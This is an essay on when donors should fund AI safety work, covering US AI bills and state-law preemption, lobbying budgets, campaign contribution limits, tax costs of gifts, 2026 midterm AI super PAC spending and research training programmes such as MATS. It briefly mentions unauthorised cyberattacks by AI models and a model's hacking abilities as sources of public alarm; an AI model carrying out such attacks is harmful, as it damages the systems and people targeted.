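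AI regulation is already an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the two contenders, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the next leader needs a "day-one plan" for regulating AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for independent testing of AI systems and a select committee, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Van Hollen replied with a plan to move existing bipartisan bills, set up a joint committee of both chambers and strengthen oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His preferred bills would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies.

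The new majority will have existing proposals to work from. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which cites a Reuters story. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have their own bill.

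Anthropic has also been circulating a draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

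The end of a Congress gives anybody who wants to change these bills an opportunity, because sponsors who reintroduce a bill can revise it first. If they do so between January and April, that period will resemble last June and July, and it will end before most Anthropic shares can be sold. This is probably the best argument for early money in federal policy.

Passing a law is harder. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there. President Trump must also sign the bill, unless two thirds of both chambers override his veto. His administration has become more open to the subject. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among its officials since April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. But even a sympathetic president can take a long time to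 reach agreement with a Congress controlled by the other party.

To illustrate how this affects the loss from delay with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 15% chance that Congress settles the main terms of an AI safety law before August 2027, a 35% chance that it does so between then and the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that it passes nothing. A gift to improve the text is useful only if there is a law and the money arrives before its terms are fixed. Waiting until August therefore loses 15 of the 50 percentage points in which the gift could help, or 30% of its value. If only laws settled by the end of 2027 matter, and 10 of the 35 later points fall within 2027, waiting loses 15 points out of 25, or 60%. Both losses are large but well below the 90% used earlier for an expiring gift, because Congress is slow enough that late money often still arrives in time.

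### Overriding state laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a five-year ban on state AI rules from President Trump's tax bill. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had estimated that the ban would block at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Most serious federal proposals since then have revived the idea. The Great American AI Act draft had a three-year version, the FRONTIER Act kept a narrower one, and both the Senate draft and Anthropic's would override some state laws. Trump has asked Congress for such a law, so he may sign a safety bill only if it overrides some state laws.

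A federal override of state law deserves more attention from early donors than most clauses, because it can cancel work that has already succeeded in the states. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. If Congress passes a sweeping override, the states would have to persuade Congress to reverse it or wait for it to expire.

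Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would preempt state laws for three years. If such a law passed in mid-2027, the states would regain their powers in mid-2030, two years after superhuman AI researchers arrive under even the slowest method in the AI Futures Project's November update. Somebody who accepts those forecasts should treat a three-year preemption as close to permanent. For somebody with a median date of 2038, like Ord's, it is a much smaller loss.

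Early donors may also have to fund part of this dispute without Anthropic's shareholders. In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. After the October leak, the company said the wording of its own override was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Its employees may well disagree with the company in public, and some have strong views on regulation. But a group that spends 2027 opposing a bill Anthropic supports can't safely count on Anthropic's shareholders to fund its 2028 budget.

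### When attention makes the window

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* described. This kind of opportunity for policy action has no set end date, and nobody could have predicted its timing in August.

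Members of Congress responded quickly with calls for action. On 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The next day, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act at once. But by 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

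Coxon's resignation was alarming, but it didn't produce a law within a month. It may have helped less directly, since AI was prominent in the November vote and the leadership contest that followed, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other events. The Associated Press also pointed to unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models as a source of alarm in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

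For donors, the practical difficulty is lead time. When a story like Coxon's breaks, reporters want an interview that afternoon, and congressional offices want a briefing that week. A grant made in response will usually pay for people who start work after the attention has faded. To be useful in time, a grant has to be made before anyone knows what the event will be. The Mythos announcement in April and the resignation in September were about five months apart. If such events continue at that rate, a group that starts nine months later will miss one or two of them. Two events are weak evidence for a rate, but a donor can dispute this estimate more easily than a general claim that "the window is open now."

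### Do early decisions last?

Campaigners often say that the first rules will shape AI policy for decades. The best general evidence on this comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. He compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed. Chance can decide a vote that close, so the two groups should be alike in most other respects, and later differences between them probably come from the vote itself.

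Narrowly passing a referendum, rather than narrowly failing, raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. This means the vote still determined whether the policy existed in about four cases out of ten. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in Congress, state legislation and referendums abroad.

That effect is very large, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one for AI. He found less persistence when people were more interested in a policy before or after the vote, and AI is now one of the most prominent policy subjects. Suggestive evidence also indicates that policies are less durable when they are easier to renegotiate. In Congress, failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form, so losing a vote may mean losing only part of a policy.

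The short history of AI rules is much less stable than that of the referendums.

| Rule | Adopted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Lawmakers delayed it, a court blocked it, and lawmakers then moved to replace it |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 2024 | They began on time in August 2025 |
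| EU rules on high-risk uses | 2024 | Legislators postponed most of them by 16 months |
| California's law on advanced AI developers (SB 53) | September 2025 | It took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Lawmakers amended it before it took effect |

Colorado is the extreme case. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how the US Justice Department intervened against Colorado's law, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement completely three days later. By June, the legislature had advanced a narrower replacement, which the governor was expected to sign.

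The two records conflict less than they appear to, because Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy exists decades later, and Colorado may well still have an AI law then, though a weaker one than it passed in 2024. In the table, the rules that have held best require published information and safety procedures from a few very large developers. The rules that were undone or delayed mostly placed duties on a wide range of businesses or depended on one president. Six rules are too few to establish a pattern, and California's has been in force for less than a year, but a donor who wants a law to survive until 2029 should probably prefer a narrow one.

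Rules also don't need to last as long if timelines are short. If the decisive period comes in 2027 or 2028, a rule that lasts three years will have provided most of its benefit, and the 100-year figure hardly matters. The immediate danger is that a rule will fail before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado.

### The GAIN AI Act and the lobbying gap

The GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to fill orders from US customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. Meanwhile, the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 and more powerful H200 chips to China.

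Safety advocates often say they lost this fight because they were outspent, and the budgets do look lopsided. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million in the first half of the year, or around $320,000 for each day Congress sat. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, one of the main safety groups that lobby, spent $310,000 all year.

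The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Big companies' totals include lobbying on taxes, antitrust and many other issues. The Action Fund isn't the only safety group in Washington, and some AI companies, including Anthropic, also lobby for safety rules. But even if safety groups together had spent ten times as much as the Action Fund, the industry would still have outspent them by about thirty to one.

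Wealthy backers don't always win, either. Technology leaders supported the 2025 ban on state AI laws, but it lost 99–1. State officials of both parties fought the ban in public, whereas the GAIN AI Act disappeared during closed negotiations over an enormous bill. Lobbying may matter more when few people are watching. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that the policies that lasted were more often ones people weren't thinking about. If that is right, an extra dollar for safety lobbying does more good in a conference committee than in a televised hearing, though two cases are weak evidence.

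The opportunity came back within a year. In July 2026, lawmakers added another chip measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the next defence bill. Nvidia and its competitor AMD were soon pressing the White House to remove or soften it (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). A donor who missed 2025 could try again in 2026 and will have another chance in 2027. But the chips that Nvidia exported in the meantime are in use, and a later law won't bring them back. Each failed attempt to tighten export rules allows another year of sales, and a year matters more when the chips are improving quickly.

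Even in 2028, the new donors may also avoid funding lobbying, as with the ordinary work in the earlier example. Most private foundations and donor-advised funds can't give much to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups, and a good deal of the new wealth will sit in these accounts. Staff can sell shares and give cash instead, but they don't get the deduction. An extra $1 million would more than quadruple what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

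### The case for letting a window pass

Some people think donors should worry less about missing these dates, and the chip bills and the Senate's history partly support them. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, sought bipartisan AI regulation and did much of the work behind closed doors, which Hickok and Rotenberg regard as a consequential mistake. No comprehensive law followed, and in 2026 the Senate, now more worried about AI, is asking him for a plan again. A donor who had saved money in 2023 would have had a better opportunity in 2026, but would have had no trained policy staff unless someone else had been paying them since 2023.

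Early rules may also be badly designed. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy think tank, examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act also depends on audits, so it probably shares some of this problem. If Congress requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies may get certificates that mean little, and lawmakers may feel they have dealt with the problem. Freitas-Groff's results make this more serious, because a bad rule can be as persistent as a good one.

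Others object to the rules themselves. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, favours a federal override of state laws. Obernolte and Trahan, who want strong federal duties, argue that companies shouldn't have to navigate "dozens of different legal regimes". In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing from the left, ask why Congress is panicking when the government could use laws it already has. They suspect that the talk of slowing down may have more to do with the companies' finances than with safety. If they are right, donors could fund complaints and lawsuits under existing law, few of which depend on what Congress does by spring.

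The objection about design is the most persuasive of these, but it isn't a reason to delay giving. Researchers need a long time to work out how to audit an AI company, and lawmakers can't do it during a seven-week comment period. For the methods to be ready for a law that passes in late 2027 or 2028, somebody has to pay for the work in the first half of 2027, before most of Anthropic's staff can sell their shares.

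## Which political gifts will later donors be unable to make up?

In most of AI safety, a donor with a thousand times the money can do in 2028 much of what an early donor left undone. Direct contributions to the campaigns of candidates who would vote on AI laws are an exception, because US law sets the same limit for every individual donor, however rich.

### What each person may give

In the 2025–26 election cycle, each person could give each federal candidate $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) notice by Stoetzer (2025), *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor could give one candidate up to $7,000, as Inside Political Law's *FEC raises contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. Donors can give to any number of candidates, and giving the maximum to twenty would have cost $140,000.

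The contribution limit applies separately to each person and each election. Someone who gave a House candidate nothing for a 2026 primary can't add the unused $3,500 to a gift in 2028, and nobody else can use it either.

Those limits ended with the election on 3 November. The FEC adjusts them for inflation only in odd-numbered years. Last time it announced the new limits on 30 January and backdated them to the day after the previous general election. The 2027–28 limits will probably appear around the end of January 2027. Two years of ordinary inflation would raise the candidate limit from $3,500 to about $3,700. A donor can give $3,500 towards a 2028 primary now and the difference once the new limit is announced.

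Other rules apply to the groups around the candidates:

| Recipient | Most one person may give | Tax-deductible | Can a DAF or private foundation pay? | Can a richer donor make it up later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal candidate | $3,500 per election in 2025–26 | No | No | No, though more donors can |
| National party committee | $44,300 per calendar year | No | No | No, though more donors can |
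| Super PAC | No limit | No | No | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) group | No limit | No | Hardly ever | Yes, from money outside charitable accounts |
| 501(c)(3) charity | No limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it gives nothing to candidates and doesn't coordinate its spending with them (Political Law Briefing, 2025). It can buy advertisements praising a candidate, but it can't pay the candidate's staff. Campaigns also pay less than super PACs for television time shortly before an election, so a dollar in the candidate's own account usually buys more.

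The party allowance for 2026 lapses on 31 December, so it is the most urgent item in the table. It is probably also the least useful, because party committees spend their money wherever they might win or lose a seat, regardless of the candidate's views on AI.

US law bars some people and organisations from giving at all. Foreign citizens without a green card can't contribute to any US election, even through a super PAC, which rules out many engineers on work visas and most European donors. Charities can't contribute either. Companies and unions can fund super PACs but not federal candidates, and companies with federal contracts can't fund either. Reimbursing somebody for a contribution is also illegal, so a rich donor can't get around the cap by giving friends money to contribute.

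### The 2028 allowance can wait until 2028

The cap makes a gift to a candidate hard to replace, but not urgent this month. The allowances for 2026 are already gone. Donors can use those for the 2028 primaries until each primary is held, which in most states will be well after Anthropic's general lockup ends.

In the earlier formula, this resembles the ordinary work that later donors avoid. An early donor needs to keep enough money available for it in December 2026. A donor who moves everything into a DAF before New Year for the deduction can never use that money for a campaign.

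Later donors may be unable to make up two kinds of political gift. The first is a gift to a candidate in a special election. If a member of Congress resigns in February, for example, the election to replace them has its own contribution limit, and the vote may come before Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. The second is an early gift to a candidate who is still deciding whether to run. It may do more than a later gift because it pays for the first staff and can discourage rivals. The size of this advantage is a guess, and it matters mostly for candidates without a party's support.

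The cap also limits a single rich donor much more than a large group of donors. If 500 eligible AI company employees each gave $7,000 to the same House candidate, the total would be $3.5 million, more than many House campaigns raise. So new wealth can partly replace an early donor's gift, but only if hundreds of newly rich people independently decide to give. The FEC publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, and the candidate's opponent might use a long list of donors from one AI company in attacks.

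### Money that has to stay out of campaigns

A DAF is an account at a 501(c)(3) charity, so none of its money can support candidates. Private foundations face the same ban. Both can pay for a 501(c)(4) group's research or public education if they track how the group spends the grant, but they can't pay for its lobbying. Most avoid making these grants because of the paperwork. Anthropic's match for staff donations covers only gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations.

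Anthropic made the Public Benefit Fund a limited liability company for flexibility. That legal form wouldn't prevent political spending, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's Anthropic equity for "lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad". About $70 billion is therefore unavailable for those uses as long as Anthropic keeps the policy.

Much of the new wealth could reach politics, because Anthropic's staff have pledged less than a tenth of their shares to charity. A thousandth of their holdings would be worth about $260 million at the offer price, more than three times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups could therefore go from short of money to well funded within a year if the staff chose to give to them.

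Some 501(c)(4) groups already have large backers. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The opening post of a donors' discussion, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), repeats a report that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Coefficient Giving, including for its 501(c)(4) work. Later donors are most likely to underfund smaller groups, or those whose demands would annoy an AI company.

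Charitable money can also fund more lobbying than people tend to assume. A charity that chooses the standard spending test may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. With a budget of $2 million, it could spend $250,000 on lobbying, not much less than the $310,000 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2025. A donor who wants more lobbying can therefore start with charities that haven't reached their limit under this test, which DAFs and foundations can also fund.

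### What giving up the deduction costs

Donors choosing between a charity and a 501(c)(4) group should compare gifts that cost the same after tax. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity can deduct $975,000, because since January 2026 federal law has ignored the part of a year's giving that falls below 0.5% of income, here $25,000. Each deducted dollar saves a taxpayer in the top bracket at most 35 cents, so the donor saves $341,250 and the gift costs $658,750 after tax. For the same after-tax cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) group.

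A dollar given to the 501(c)(4) group therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. State taxes can raise that ratio. In California, the deduction might save this donor about another $100,000.

The hurdle can disappear for smaller gifts. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in a year only reaches the 0.5% floor, so none of the gift is deductible, and it costs the same whichever type of group receives it.

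The calculation is quite different for people who hold AI company stock. A donor who sells $1 million of listed shares that cost almost nothing and were held for over a year owes 23.8% in federal tax, leaving $762,000. Donating the shares to a charity instead avoids that tax and earns the deduction, so the donor gives up only $420,750 of that $762,000. Giving shares directly to a 501(c)(4) group also avoids the tax on the gain but earns no deduction, and the group may owe some tax if it spends money on elections.

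| Gift to charity | Charity receives | Cost to donor | 501(c)(4) gift at the same cost | How much better a 501(c)(4) dollar must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in cash | $1 million | $658,750 | $658,750 in cash | 1.5 times |
| $1 million in shares | $1 million | $420,750 | $552,000 in shares | 1.8 times |
| $1 million in shares, matched three for one | $4 million | $420,750 | $552,000 in shares | 7.2 times |

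The last row gives the best reason to expect 501(c)(4) groups to stay short of money after the lockup. A longer-serving Anthropic employee who can still get the match must forgo giving $4 million to charities in order to give $552,000 to a lobbying group. Few people will think a dollar does seven times as much good at the lobbying group. An early donor with cash and no match only has to think it does 1.5 times as much.

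### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in November's elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, the network around Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

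Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two donations can be used to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that many people had assumed the opposite. However, a group with $40 million for public education can save its unrestricted gifts for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million himself, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

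The table combines Stan's figures with the race-by-race account in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
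| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

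White's count for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Counts for the New York race also differ. Sledge found in FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their total spending on primaries.

That New York House primary was the most expensive test. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI. He warned that the attack on him would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Associated Press, 2026). Public First outspent his attackers by almost two to one, but he still lost to Micah Lasher. About $23 million went into the race, though Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and might vote much the same way on AI as Bores would have.

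Meta's money went mostly to state politics. The company committed $65 million to four super PACs, then took back $25 million during the summer, according to Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which relays a New York Times report. Its main committee refunded $22 million, and its California group refunded $3 million after spending about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them. Brockman also reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

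These results can't prove that political spending is ineffective. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and were heading for at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). In a year like that, Republicans in close races were likely to lose with or without AI money. Public First's success in Colorado is also weak evidence that spending works, since the Democrat there might well have won anyway. Rich backers with other aims did badly too, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026).

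Win rates are even less informative, because donors choose their races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate of about 91% mostly reflects how many safe races it entered. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, probably to buy goodwill with candidates who would win anyway.

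No one has compared similar races that did and didn't receive AI money, which would be necessary to measure its effect. The national swing between parties can't explain the New York primary result, since every candidate was a Democrat. That result shows that $15 million doesn't guarantee a win in a contested primary. Bores might have finished much lower without the money, or higher if neither side had spent anything.

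These figures are all for super PACs, which later donors can fund without limit. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. One Anthropic employee could give Public First $5 million in 2028, fifty times as much as an early donor who gives $100,000 now.

### Is a candidate gift worth five 501(c)(4) gifts?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political gifts for AI safety, wrote in the discussion that Eevee started that some gifts to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s", which are nonprofits that can lobby. In that comment, dated 1 October 2025, he offered to advise US permanent residents who had at least $20,000 to give.

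His comment gives no calculation. He may have good reasons for leaving it out, since a public list of target races would help the other side, and he may know things about particular candidates that he tells only to donors. But nobody outside those conversations can check the figure. He also made the estimate a year before the midterms, when much less AI money was in politics.

Suppose 29 people each give $3,500 to a candidate for a primary, about $100,000 in all, and this raises the candidate's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. For these donations to do five times as much good as giving $100,000 to the best 501(c)(4) group, the victory would have to be worth roughly as much as giving that group $25 million. If the donations raised the chance by 10 points, the victory would have to be worth only about $5 million.

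Those are high values for a single seat. $25 million would cover the Action Fund's lobbying for about eighty years at its 2025 rate. A legislator who writes the main AI bill and spends years getting it passed might be worth that much, but one more reliable vote in a majority of 258 almost certainly isn't. The value also depends on who would win otherwise, and could be close to zero if the rival is somebody like Lasher.

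The fivefold figure is therefore most believable for small, early contests, where $100,000 is a large part of a campaign's budget and the candidate would lead on AI. Many of these will be for state legislatures, whose members wrote both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States set their own contribution limits, and in those that set none, a later donor may be able to make up the whole sum.

Even if Stein-Perlman is right, contribution caps limit how much an individual can give on his advice. At $7,000 per candidate, $20,000 covers fewer than three candidates, and a donor with $1 million who finds twenty good ones still has $860,000 left. Anything beyond the caps has to go to super PACs or other groups, and a richer donor could make those gifts later.

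### Backlash, disclosure and party labels

Political money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who wanted Congress to do more to prevent pandemics, ran in a Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. A super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. The money became an issue in the race, and Flynn finished a distant second. He was a first-time candidate whom few voters knew, so he would probably have done worse with no advertising, but the spending beyond the first million or two may well have cost him votes.

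By 2026, opponents were attacking candidates over AI money. The advocacy group Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with campaign ads about holding tech companies to account, compared with two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One ad attacked Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voters were especially angry about data centres. Voters may not distinguish between a company that wants regulation and one that doesn't.

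This makes early donors who don't work in AI somewhat more valuable. A candidate can defend $7,000 from a local doctor more easily than $7,000 from an Anthropic engineer, and donors from AI companies are about to become much more common.

Disclosure can also hurt the donor, because FEC records are permanent and searchable. A policy researcher who gives to Democrats in 2027 may find it harder to get a job in a Republican administration or a meeting with a Republican senator, and that damage could easily outweigh the benefit of $7,000 to a campaign. People who expect to work in government, or to run an organisation that lobbies both parties, probably have the most to lose.

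Democrats can't pass an AI safety law without Republican votes, so a donor who wants such a law has a reason to fund the few Republicans who would vote for it, starting with those who could face an industry-funded challenger in a 2028 primary. A donor looking only at recent results would give to Democrats instead, because most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost.

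## Does training researchers and grantmakers have to start before the money arrives?

Early donors have good reason to pay for training now, because both researchers and the grantmakers who choose between research groups take time to train. A political campaign can spend a contribution in the week it arrives, but a research group first has to find people to hire, and they usually started training a year or more earlier. If researchers and grantmakers are scarce when the new wealth arrives, much of it could go into higher salaries or sit in donor-advised funds. But the best-known training programme already has a large grant, and AI may do much of the research before today's beginners become good at it.

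### From first course to leading a team

Many newcomers begin with a part-time online course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches the basics of AI safety. Some then get a little money to try their own research. By April 2026 BlueDot had made 77 small grants, averaging about $650, mostly to people taking its courses or helping to run them (Landes, *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, 2026).

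The next stage is often a fellowship. MATS, probably the best-known one, pairs about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors who are established researchers. Around 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. About 600 reached the final selection step, where mentors ranked the candidates who wanted to work with them, and about 120 got offers. More than a quarter of applicants had applied in an earlier round, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so getting a fellowship can take several attempts.

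The fellowship lasts 12 weeks. Most fellows agree on a project with their mentor in the first weeks, write a research plan and present a poster at a closing symposium (*Applying to MATS*). Some then stay for an extension. In 2024 it lasted four months, and fellows needed their mentor's endorsement and outside funding to join (*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*).

| Stage | Time | Cost to a funder, per person |
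|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 1–3 months, part-time | Small |
| Preparing and applying | 4–12 months | Nothing, or a small grant |
| Fellowship | 3 months | $39,000 in stipend and computing, plus housing, meals, travel and staff |
| Extension | 4 months | About $52,000 at the same monthly rates |
| First job, until the person runs their own projects | 1–2 years | Perhaps $200,000–300,000 a year |
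| Becoming ready to lead a team | 2–3 more years | The same, plus the team's budget |

A beginner needs roughly one to two years to become employable as a researcher, and four to seven years to become able to lead a team. These totals add up rough estimates of the time taken by the course, applying and the two job stages. The salary costs are also rough estimates.

Some people train much faster. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes a newcomer who won a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026 without any machine-learning experience on their CV. Experienced engineers can skip most of the usual training path. The field is also young enough that someone can become a senior figure in two or three years.

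The MATS fellowship is getting more expensive. Summer 2026 fellows received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives the autumn rates as $5,000 and $8,000 a month, so over three months the stipend stayed the same and the computing budget doubled. The full cost per fellow is higher. Coefficient Giving gave MATS nearly $40 million in 2025. If that pays for one year at the new rate of three cohorts a year, or about 360 fellows, each fellow costs roughly $110,000. If it has to last two years, each costs half that.

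### What the alumni figures leave open

About 80% of MATS alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded an organisation or company in the field, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. These figures may overstate the programme's effect, because MATS now accepts only about 1 in 20 applicants, and many of the people it picks would probably have found a job in AI safety anyway.

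Its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 is more detailed but has the same weakness. Only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Among respondents whose last cohort ran around the second half of 2024, 17 of 23 had published something since, compared with 12 of 33 from the newest cohorts. This is consistent with research output taking about a year to appear after a fellowship, though the groups are tiny.

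When the survey also asked what had helped, respondents mentioned improved research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and professional connections 24 times. However, the written summary of the same survey ranks connections and CVs well above skill. This matters to donors because a programme that teaches people to do research adds researchers to the field, while one that mainly supplies credentials and introductions may only change who gets a fixed number of jobs. In an earlier survey, only about a quarter of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by a month or more (*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*).

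Nobody can settle this without a comparison group, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of 17 programmes had published one. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The programmes have already done most of the work for a proper study by scoring their applicants and keeping the contact details of those they reject. MATS could compare the last people who got offers from each mentor with the first people on that mentor's waiting list. Freitas-Groff used this method to study close referendums, and the MATS study would probably cost less than a handful of fellowships. If a donor paid for it this winter, the first results could be ready when Anthropic's staff start choosing where to give.

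### Why money doesn't speed this up much

MATS has found many more mentors since the winter of 2023–24, which makes the field's usual explanation, a shortage of mentors, a little less convincing. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 63 scholars and 20 mentors that winter. By summer 2026, the number of mentors had grown fivefold while the number of fellows had only doubled. There are now about 1.2 fellows for each mentor, down from three, perhaps because the newer mentors have demanding jobs and take one fellow each. Many of them work at AI companies or at research groups such as METR and Redwood, which donors will try to expand with the new wealth, so their spare time could get scarcer in 2027.

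Extra money does little to help researchers develop judgement faster. They learn which ideas are worth trying partly by finishing projects and seeing which ones fail. If a project takes three to seven months, three in a row take nine to 21 months. A larger budget could fund all three at once, but a beginner then couldn't apply the lessons of the first project to the second. Ord's point about serial depth applies to a person's education as well as to a research field.

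AI tools might shorten the cycle. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them an older or a newer AI model. Those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The study was a pilot on a single engineering task and did not measure learning. Still, a trainee who gets results in half the time could plausibly complete more projects in a year, at least where experiments are the slow part.

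The economist Austan Goolsbee compared US federal research spending with survey data on scientists' pay in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He found that a large part of each increase in spending went into higher pay for people who were already doing the work, because most research money pays salaries and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. The effect was strongest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

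AI safety can recruit more easily than 1990s physics could, since a good machine-learning engineer can switch to it within months. But it has to compete with AI companies for the same engineers. If the field's budget tripled in a year while the number of researchers grew by 30%, spending per researcher would be 2.3 times as high. Some of the extra money would buy useful computing, but a good deal would probably go to higher pay.

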